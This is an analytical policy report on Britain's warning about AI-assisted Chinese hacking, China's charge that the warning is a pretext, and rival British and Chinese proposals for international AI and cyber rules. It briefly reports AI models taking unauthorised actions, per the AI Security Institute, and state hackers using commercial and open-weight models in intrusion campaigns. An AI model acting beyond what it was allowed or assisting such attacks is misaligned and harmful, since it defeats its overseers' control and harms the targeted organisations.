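Investigators may also find AI use harder to detect over time. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's service. A group that runs an open-weight model itself leaves no records with an AI provider, and quieter programs would leave fewer signs on the victim's network. A fall in reported cases before 2028 could therefore mean that Chinese hackers had stopped using AI or that they had become better at hiding it. The second would be far more likely if AI was still improving and criminals were still using it.

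On the present evidence, 80 to 90% seems a reasonable estimate for China and may be low. State-linked groups have already used AI in two substantial campaigns, more than a year before 2028 begins. The tools are cheap, and an intelligence service has little reason to stop using something that saves so much labour.

Horne's claim about infrastructure needs different evidence, such as a Chinese group using AI to get into a British water company's control systems and stay there. These systems hold few secrets worth stealing, so spying would be an unlikely motive.

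## Whether the warning is a pretext to hold back Chinese AI

Mao Ning accused Britain of using hacking allegations "as a pretext to curb China's AI development", in the English wording that Xinhua carried. The evidence that Chinese groups already hack with AI does not settle this charge, because the charge is about Britain's motive.

The charge has some support, mostly from MI5's warnings about research ties with China. The NCSC's review is poor evidence for it, because the NCSC's reported recommendations would not slow down a Chinese AI company.

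### What would have to be true

The warning is a pretext only if people in the British government want Chinese AI to develop more slowly, the warning helps to slow it, and that wish explains why the NCSC issued the warning. The hacking allegations are not a pretext if the NCSC would have warned about the same hackers had China bought all its AI from abroad. This holds even if some ministers welcome slower Chinese AI development as a side effect.

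British officials could sincerely fear Chinese hackers and also want Western AI companies to stay ahead. Calling the warning a pretext implies the stronger claim that security is mainly a cover story.

Britain also has limited power to hold back Chinese AI. It does not make the most advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. It could act mainly through its universities, its power to block foreign investment, and Arm, a Cambridge company that licenses chip designs to manufacturers worldwide. A warning could also hold back Chinese AI indirectly by putting customers off Chinese products, in Britain and in other countries that pay attention to the NCSC.

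### What the NCSC asked for

The NCSC asked British organisations to spend more on their own defences, and the summary of its press release did not mention China. The practical work in the review was also defensive. Constantin reported that the NCSC's Early Warning service had alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a possible break-in to their systems. British companies could follow the NCSC's advice, and become harder for Chinese hackers to attack, without using DeepSeek any less.

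Three weeks later the NCSC issued a warning about AI-assisted attacks that, according to the press account, did not mention China or the FBI's recent finding that attackers using ARTEX favoured DeepSeek's models. An agency looking for an excuse to discredit Chinese models would probably have used that finding.

In the advance extracts in The Straits Times, Horne also accused Russia of sustained attempts to get into British military networks, and Iran of malicious operations around the world, including against Britain and against individuals it sees as a threat. This makes it hard to describe the speech as a campaign against China alone. It answers Mao's narrower charge less well, since Horne singled out China when he talked about AI. But neither Russia nor Iran has an AI industry close to China's, so an honest analyst would probably have singled out China too.

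### British measures and American ones

American policy fits Mao's description much better than British policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also apply to many foreign companies whose products depend on American technology. In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, to a list of companies that American firms cannot supply without a licence. Washington has loosened some of these controls at times and tightened others, but American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead of China in AI.

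Britain has narrower powers of its own. It requires export licences for some advanced chip technology. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block deals that threaten national security, and buyers must notify the government of many acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The Act applies to buyers from every country. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

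Britain does not seem to have adopted a general ban on Chinese AI models or an equivalent of the American chip controls. Neither Mao nor Xiao Xinguang mentioned such a measure, though both would have had good reason to. The main British actions involving Chinese organisations in the year before the review had other targets, with one partial exception.

| Date | British action | Target | Likely effect on Chinese AI |
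|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sanctions | Two companies accused of supporting hacking | Very small |
| February 2026 | Security briefing for university heads | Interference by China and Russia | Indirect |
| May and June 2026 | Sanctions | Chinese entities accused of links to Russia | None intended, on the stated grounds |
| September 2026 | MI5 espionage alert | One Chinese funder of research | Ends some joint AI research |

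Global Times ran headlines about China's protests against Britain's sanctions of May and June. The sanctions show that Britain was willing to punish Chinese organisations in 2026, but that dispute was about Russia.

Britain's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is a better precedent for China's argument. In July 2020 ministers banned mobile operators from buying new Huawei equipment for their 5G networks and told them to remove any already installed there by the end of 2027. American sanctions led to the ban. They had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and the NCSC advised that it could therefore no longer be confident about the security of the company's future equipment. Officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that a warning about Chinese AI is the first step towards a similar ban.

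The NCSC's warning would be a bad justification for banning Chinese models. It concerns what Chinese state hackers might do with AI, and they can use any model that they can download, rent or steal. Stopping a British hospital from using DeepSeek would not hinder them. Ministers might have separate reasons to restrict a Chinese model, such as a worry about patients' data going to servers in China. But if they cited the forecast for 2028 as the reason for a ban, Mao's charge would become much more credible.

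### MI5's warnings about research and spying

The partial exception is MI5's alert of 30 September 2026 about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, MI5 said that the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund research that would improve the ministry's spying. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to its projects on AI, cyber security, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

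MI5 accepted that many of these academics acted in good faith. The Next Web's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026) reported that some may not have known that CGTRI was paying. But under the National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence by doing something that they know, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service. MI5's alert made it much harder for anyone still working with CGTRI to plead ignorance. Security Minister Dan Jarvis wrote to the head of every British university about ending such arrangements.

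The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". It lodged "solemn representations" and told British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation. This was stronger than Mao's answer five weeks later, but the alert also threatened people with prosecution.

This is the clearest recent case of a British agency trying to end work that could contribute to Chinese AI. Two of the four subjects, covert communications and steganography, are much more useful to spies than to an AI company, which fits MI5's stated reason well. MI5 also named one funder and left other research with Chinese universities legal. A hundred academics is a very small number compared with China's AI researchers, and not all of the hundred were working on AI.

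Whatever MI5's motive was, the alert could do more damage to Chinese research than the agency intended. Kernohan (2026) pointed out in *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration*, an article for the higher education site Wonkhe, that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations. Universities also find it very hard to trace the source of an overseas partner's money. A cautious university might therefore drop a harmless project, for example on medical imaging, because it could not rule out a link to CGTRI.

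British security services had usually raised such worries in private, and Kernohan suspected that they went public because private warnings had not worked well enough. In February 2026, for example, Horne and Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave a closed briefing to vice-chancellors from more than 70 institutions, according to *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China* (Donaldson, 2026). Horne's involvement gives Beijing some reason to see the NCSC's review and the pressure on universities as parts of one policy. However, the briefing also covered Russia, and it discussed foreign attempts to influence research and teaching, which have little to do with holding back AI.

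McCallum's annual speech on 13 October covered an even wider range of threats. He put Russia first, calling it "aggressor number one", and described Iranian plots that had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reported that China was one of the three countries mainly responsible for a fourfold rise in state threats over ten years.

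McCallum told technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors". Koopman (2026), in *'Expect to be spied on'*, reported that McCallum also pointed to a destructive cyber attack on a British energy generator. Koopman did not name a culprit. The embassy called McCallum's claims about China slander and said that China did not interfere in other countries' affairs and posed "no threat to any country". It did not complain that Britain was trying to hold back Chinese AI, a complaint Mao made later.

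The June warning is even less relevant to AI. MI5 and its Five Eyes partners said that Chinese spies were using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. The embassy replied with a charge of hypocrisy, calling the warning a "clumsy self-staged show of thief crying catch thief", according to Global Times. The warning might make people wary of flattering messages from recruiters, but it would not affect a Chinese AI laboratory.

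An older speech by McCallum is better evidence of the motive that Mao described. In a 2022 joint address with the head of the FBI, published by MI5, he discussed China's ambition to catch up with the West in core technologies and overtake it. He told business and research leaders that this meant "standing on your shoulders to get ahead of you", and he named AI as a field in which their knowledge interested the Chinese Communist Party. The speech shows that four years before the NCSC's review, British intelligence was worried about China's technological progress and shared this worry with the Americans. McCallum objected to how China acquired technology, but a government that fears a rival getting ahead also has a reason to slow it down.

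### Britain's wish for better relations

AsiaOne reports that ministers tried to improve relations and increase trade with China in 2025 and 2026, so they were not behaving like a government looking for excuses to confront it. They approved a Chinese embassy in London that will be China's largest in Europe. Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited China early in 2026, and McCallum and Horne briefed the vice-chancellors soon afterwards.

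The collapse of a spying case in 2025 also suggests that the warning is not a pretext. Prosecutors had charged two men with spying for Beijing but dropped the case in September, shortly before the trial. They said they could not go ahead because the government had declined to testify under oath about whether China was a national security threat at the time, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. Starmer rejected accusations that ministers had interfered. Whatever the reason, the government passed up an excellent chance to portray China as a threat in court.

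About a month after the case collapsed, MI5 head McCallum described China as a daily threat to British security. PBS's *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat* (2025), an AP report, noted that his remarks increased the pressure on the authorities to explain the collapse. His remarks caused difficulty for ministers, which suggests that the agencies' public warnings do not simply follow the government's position on China.

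Others in Britain thought ministers were too soft on China and slow to act against it. That October, the foreign policy institute Chatham House argued for a tougher response in *China spy case shows the UK must do more* (2025). It gave the example of Edinburgh's city council, which had scrapped a friendship agreement with a Taiwanese city after pressure from China. It also said businesses and universities were struggling to weigh the rewards of their ties with China against the risks.

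The wish for trade is only a partial answer to Mao, because a government can welcome Chinese investment in factories and still want to limit Chinese AI. The US, for example, sells China farm products but withholds chips. Ministers and intelligence officials can also want different things. The NCSC describes its assessments as "independent key judgements" that inform policy (NCSC). If they are independent, the trade ministry's hopes are poor evidence of what the NCSC's analysts think.

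### Western hacking and the charge of double standards

Xiao accused the West of building AI weapons while denying others the means to deter them. The best evidence that the West is building such weapons is the Financial Times report, which Guo and Li summarised, that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations. The report is better evidence of preparation than of any particular attack on China.

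The Financial Times report concerns an American agency and an American company, but it matters to the British case because GCHQ and the NSA are close partners. It also gives readers a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign that used Claude, because a company that helps the NSA is not a neutral judge of China. Anthropic published that account in November 2025, seven months before the report. The evidence does not rest on Anthropic alone, since Microsoft blamed a different Chinese group for a different campaign, but Microsoft is also an American company.

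Britain has its own offensive cyber organisation, the National Cyber Force, set up in 2020 as a partnership between GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it belongs to the same agency as some of Britain's hackers. Under the force's published principles, its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated, but outsiders have no list of operations to check against them. The force is very probably using AI, given how much work AI already saves other hackers.

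The AI Security Institute's findings about unauthorised actions by American models count against the pretext charge. British officials trying to present Chinese AI as uniquely dangerous would probably not have drawn attention to faults in American models.

The institute does, however, have some ties to British intelligence. It contributes expertise to MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre, as do the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. Rediff reported that British intelligence agencies are also working with the institute to keep a capability advantage over people who seek to misuse AI. That gives some support to Xiao's view that the West wants to protect an advantage, but it does not show that the advantage is for attacking, since defenders also need to know what the best models can do.

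The charge of double standards is strong against any British complaint about spying with AI, because Britain and its closest ally spy on other countries' computer systems, and the Americans, at least, seem to be preparing to do it with AI. The NCSC's forecast of "routine" AI use covers that kind of spying. The charge is weaker against Horne's warning about infrastructure, because a government can spy on foreign ministries and object to foreign footholds in its power stations without contradicting itself. China says that the NSA has prepared to disrupt China's national time service. If that is true, the United States cannot defend itself this way, though Britain might be able to.

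The British assessment of China could still be true, because a Chinese agency could be using DeepSeek whether or not the NSA uses Mythos. If anything, NSA use of Mythos would make Chinese use of DeepSeek more likely. The NSA has expert hackers and many tools to choose from, so its interest in AI suggests that AI is worth having, and Chinese agencies can see this too.

### How much the motive matters

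A bad motive makes a warning less informative, but it does not make the warning false. Motive matters most where outsiders cannot check the NCSC's claims themselves. To use invented figures, suppose an impartial agency would publish a claim like Horne's in 90% of cases where it was true and 10% of cases where it was false. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely to be true should then raise that estimate to 90% on hearing it. If the agency wanted to damage China, it might publish in 90% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones, and the same reader should raise the estimate only to 60%.

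A possible pretext is only a slight reason to doubt the forecast of AI use by 2028, because readers can look at the campaigns that Anthropic and Microsoft described and at a tool that anyone could download. It is a much stronger reason to doubt Horne's claim about Chinese intent towards British infrastructure, because he published no evidence that would let readers judge the claim without trusting the NCSC.

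## International rules on AI and cyber attacks: what each government wants

In her answer to the NCSC, Mao Ning called for new international rules, made at the United Nations (UN), on the cyber security risks of AI. British governments have generally held that existing international law covers what states do online, and Britain's proposals in 2026 were mostly about the companies that build AI. The two governments want some of the same things, but neither has proposed banning spying, which accounts for most of the hacking that Britain has publicly blamed on China.

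### The rules that already exist

Since 2015 the UN has had 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Experts from 20 governments, including those of Britain, China, Russia and the United States, wrote them, and the General Assembly then called on every member state to follow them. Under one norm, a state should not breach international law by intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure or stopping it from serving the public. Under others, states should not knowingly let attackers use their territory, and should help when another country's infrastructure comes under attack.

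China accepts these norms. Wang Lei, speaking for the Chinese delegation at the UN's cyber talks, called the framework that contains them a "valuable consensus" (Wang, 2025, *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei*).

A state does not break the law by ignoring a voluntary norm, but states are also bound by international law, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. All states have agreed that this law applies in cyberspace, according to the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Australian Statement on International Law* (2026). They disagree about how it applies. At a July meeting, Switzerland spoke for 33 countries and listed five areas that still need work, including sovereignty, self-defence and the laws of war, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

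Few countries have published their own reading of how international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, put the number at 37. The EU told the July meeting that the number was over 100, but that total includes countries covered by the joint positions of the EU and the African Union, which together have about 80 members.

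A UN working group on cyber security finished its work in July 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over. The General Assembly set up the forum by resolution that November, according to China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). The forum held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two working groups, one covering new threats to critical infrastructure.

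Members could therefore discuss Mao's proposal in the existing Global Mechanism, but it could also be left out of both that forum and the UN's separate talks on AI. In July, some delegates asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate those talks, which cover only non-military uses. Progress would also be slow, because the Global Mechanism works by consensus and any member can block a new rule.

### Why the norms leave spying and blame unsettled

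The infrastructure norm covers damage and disruption. An intruder who copies files from the Foreign Office harms Britain without damaging any infrastructure, and international law has no general ban on peacetime spying. Britain and China both have large intelligence services that benefit from this gap.

Prepositioning is harder to classify, because hackers who get into a water company's network and wait have not yet disrupted the supply. The norm clearly forbids later sabotage, but a diplomatic protest at that point would do little to help people who had lost their water.

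Britain's reading of international law also limits which cyber operations it can call illegal. In a 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a specific rule against entering another country's computer systems. On that view, an intrusion is illegal only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on coercive interference in a state's affairs. China takes a broader view of sovereignty. If that view prevailed, much more hacking would be unlawful, and Britain would have a better legal case against the operations it blames on China.

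Mao's complaint about evidence has some support in the 2015 report, where the experts wrote that governments should substantiate accusations that another state has committed wrongful acts online. Wright, however, said that a state has no legal duty to publish the information behind an attribution. The two positions are compatible, since the experts' recommendation is not binding and a government could present its evidence in private.

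That sentence also does not fit the NCSC's review well, because the review's forecast and ranking do not identify any wrongful act by China. It applies better to Britain's attributions, such as those behind the December 2025 sanctions. China rejected those and called itself "the biggest victim of cyberattacks", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

No UN body can investigate a claim like the UK's and rule on it. New rules would not change this unless states also created an investigator and gave it access to their intelligence, which neither the UK nor China is likely to do.

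### What China proposes

China's fullest recent statement on the subject is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which it gave to the July meeting. China proposed that "no country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means", and its examples included energy, transport, water, finance and the defence industry. This is stricter than the 2015 norm, which covers only damage that breaches international law. But China did not mention spying or prepositioning, or suggest how to check that states were complying.

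The paper also calls for new "international cyberspace rules", but neither it nor Mao specified whether these should be binding. A treaty would face a lot of opposition. At the July meeting, the Pacific island states warned against moving too quickly towards new legal obligations, because many countries still lack the lawyers to apply existing ones. In March, delegates broadly agreed to prioritise carrying out existing agreements over negotiating new ones, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

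Much of the paper is about freedom to develop and trade technology. China wants states to respect each other's "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to choose its AI products and how it develops AI. It opposes "over-securitization", or treating too many things as security threats. Mao made the same argument against Britain in accusing it of wanting to curb Chinese AI. China also rejects "small-circle governance", its term for rules that a few countries make alone.

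Chinese officials acknowledge that AI makes hacking more dangerous. In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, told a UN event in Xi'an that some models were "reportedly capable of attacking critical infrastructure". Sun also called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and quoted President Xi Jinping's view that AI must stay under human control at all times (Sun 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*).

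Besides working through the UN, China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) describes as the first intergovernmental AI body. Foreign Minister Wang Yi welcomed "all parties" to join, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). Western governments may still hesitate to join a body that China designed.

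### What Britain proposes

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, wants countries to agree on AI safeguards through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the aim was a single set of global principles and standards. AI minister Kanishka Narayan also argued for working with other countries, because developers now distribute capable models openly and no country can isolate itself from them (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

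On 30 November Burnham gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact". It has four principles:

- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
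- independent experts check how developers manage those risks
- developers build AI for good uses and keep it away from "bad actors"

In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham suggested that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, but he did not give the numbers. His comparison gives some idea of the "marked rise" that the NCSC had described six days earlier.

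The compact and Mao's answer address different problems. Burnham's main worry was that companies might soon use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, and most of his principles concern how developers behave. A government could use its own AI to hack its neighbours and still follow most of them. For such attacks, Britain still relies on existing law and the voluntary norms.

Britain also wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law. The government has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain is therefore asking other countries to accept principles that it has not yet made binding on AI developers at home.

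### Where the proposals agree and conflict

| Subject | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New international rules, binding or not | Existing law for states, agreed principles for AI developers |
| Main forum | The UN | The G20 in 2027 |
| Human control of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Testing of AI models | Global standards for rating risk | Independent checks on developers |
| Access to models | Encourage open source | Keep models from bad actors |
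| State spying | No proposal | No proposal |

China and Britain are closer on testing than they sound. China wants governments to lead it and Britain wants independent experts to, but the AI Security Institute, which Britain is offering to other countries, is part of the British government. Either approach would require agreement on which abilities make a model dangerous and how to measure them. Engineers could work on that while diplomats argued about hacking. Agreeing on who does the testing would be harder, because a developer that hands over an unreleased model has to trust the tester not to copy it or pass on what they learn.

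Open-weight models are likely to cause more disagreement. Sun called for governments to "encourage open source and openness", and many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate on getting models to good actors, but developers cannot control who uses a model once they publish its weights. If the Manchester Compact limited the release of the most capable models, it would restrict Chinese companies' business much more than the NCSC's warning does, and Mao's claim that Britain wants to hold back Chinese AI would have concrete support. Burnham has not proposed such a limit.

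The choice of forum is less of an obstacle. China is a member of the G20, so it can hardly call the group a small circle that shuts it out. In 2015 the G20's leaders, including Xi, agreed that governments should not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security fits the Chinese objection better. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither China nor the United States signed.

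On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His plan would combine the UN, the forum China prefers, with the kind of checks Britain wants. His deadline falls in November 2027, the month of Britain's G20 summit. Negotiators could settle the main points at the summit and leave the UN to extend them to other countries, though they might also end up drafting two competing texts.

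The United States could block either plan. Hours before Burnham's speech in September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Burnham seems to want language that Trump can accept. He told MPs that the four principles were a start on global "guardrails" and noted that this was Trump's word.

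In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs both the United States and China to take part. This seems right. American companies make the strongest public models, so an agreement without the United States would miss the most capable systems. Attackers around the world already use Chinese models, and if China stayed out, they would still have good models that nobody had agreed to test.

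### Channels between London and Beijing

Britain and China have made agreements and held talks on these subjects for more than a decade. In 2015 they promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking. A text in UNIDIR's database also commits them to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious activity. In December 2018 Britain accused APT10, a group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, of breaking the promise on commercial secrets.

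British and Chinese officials met in Beijing in May 2025 to discuss AI. Sun co-chaired the meeting, and the two sides agreed to keep in touch about global rules, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2026 Yvette Cooper, as Foreign Secretary, told Wang Yi that Britain was willing to deepen cooperation on AI. Wang asked Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way". Both statements come from the Chinese ministry's account, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026).

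The most relevant channel is the Cyber Dialogue, which British and Chinese security officials set up in January 2026 after a series of hacking accusations. Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) reported that the forum would let officials discuss deterrence privately and help prevent escalation. Computer Weekly reported that senior officials would have a direct line to discuss incidents, but that those involved did not expect it to stop Chinese attacks.

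The dialogue could ease the dispute over evidence. British officials could use it to describe an intrusion in more detail than they would publish, and Chinese officials could ask what Horne's claim about intent was based on. It would not help much where the evidence is intelligence that Britain most needs to keep from China.

British and Chinese academics and companies also have a channel for talks. In January 2026 Peking University and RUSI held a two-day meeting on subjects including ransomware and cross-border crime, according to Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026). Cooperation on these crimes is easier than on state espionage because the criminals attack both countries.

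Neither government seems to have publicly suspended any of these talks after 4 November. But they never published the agreement behind the Cyber Dialogue, so they could have cancelled or postponed a meeting without outsiders knowing.

### Whether the warning damages Britain's credibility

There is little sign so far of the damage to Britain's credibility that Mao said the warning would cause. Four weeks after Mao spoke, Burnham was still promoting his compact, and no G20 member is known to have turned it down because of the NCSC's review. Governments often accuse each other of spying and negotiate anyway, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout their nuclear arms talks.

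Beijing has reasons to doubt that Britain is neutral. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". But in the UN speech promoting his G20 plan, Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Before he went to the Liaison Committee, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he planned to call OpenAI's. His office mentioned no call to a Chinese developer.

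Britain brought China into the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China signed. The British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance.

The AI Security Institute is Britain's best asset on this issue because it has reported serious faults in American models as well as praising their abilities. But it also contributes expertise to MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre. A Chinese company might reasonably refuse to show an unreleased model to an institute with that connection, just as a British company would hesitate to show one to a Chinese institute that worked with the Ministry of State Security. Joint tests of already released models by several countries' institutes would require less trust from both sides.
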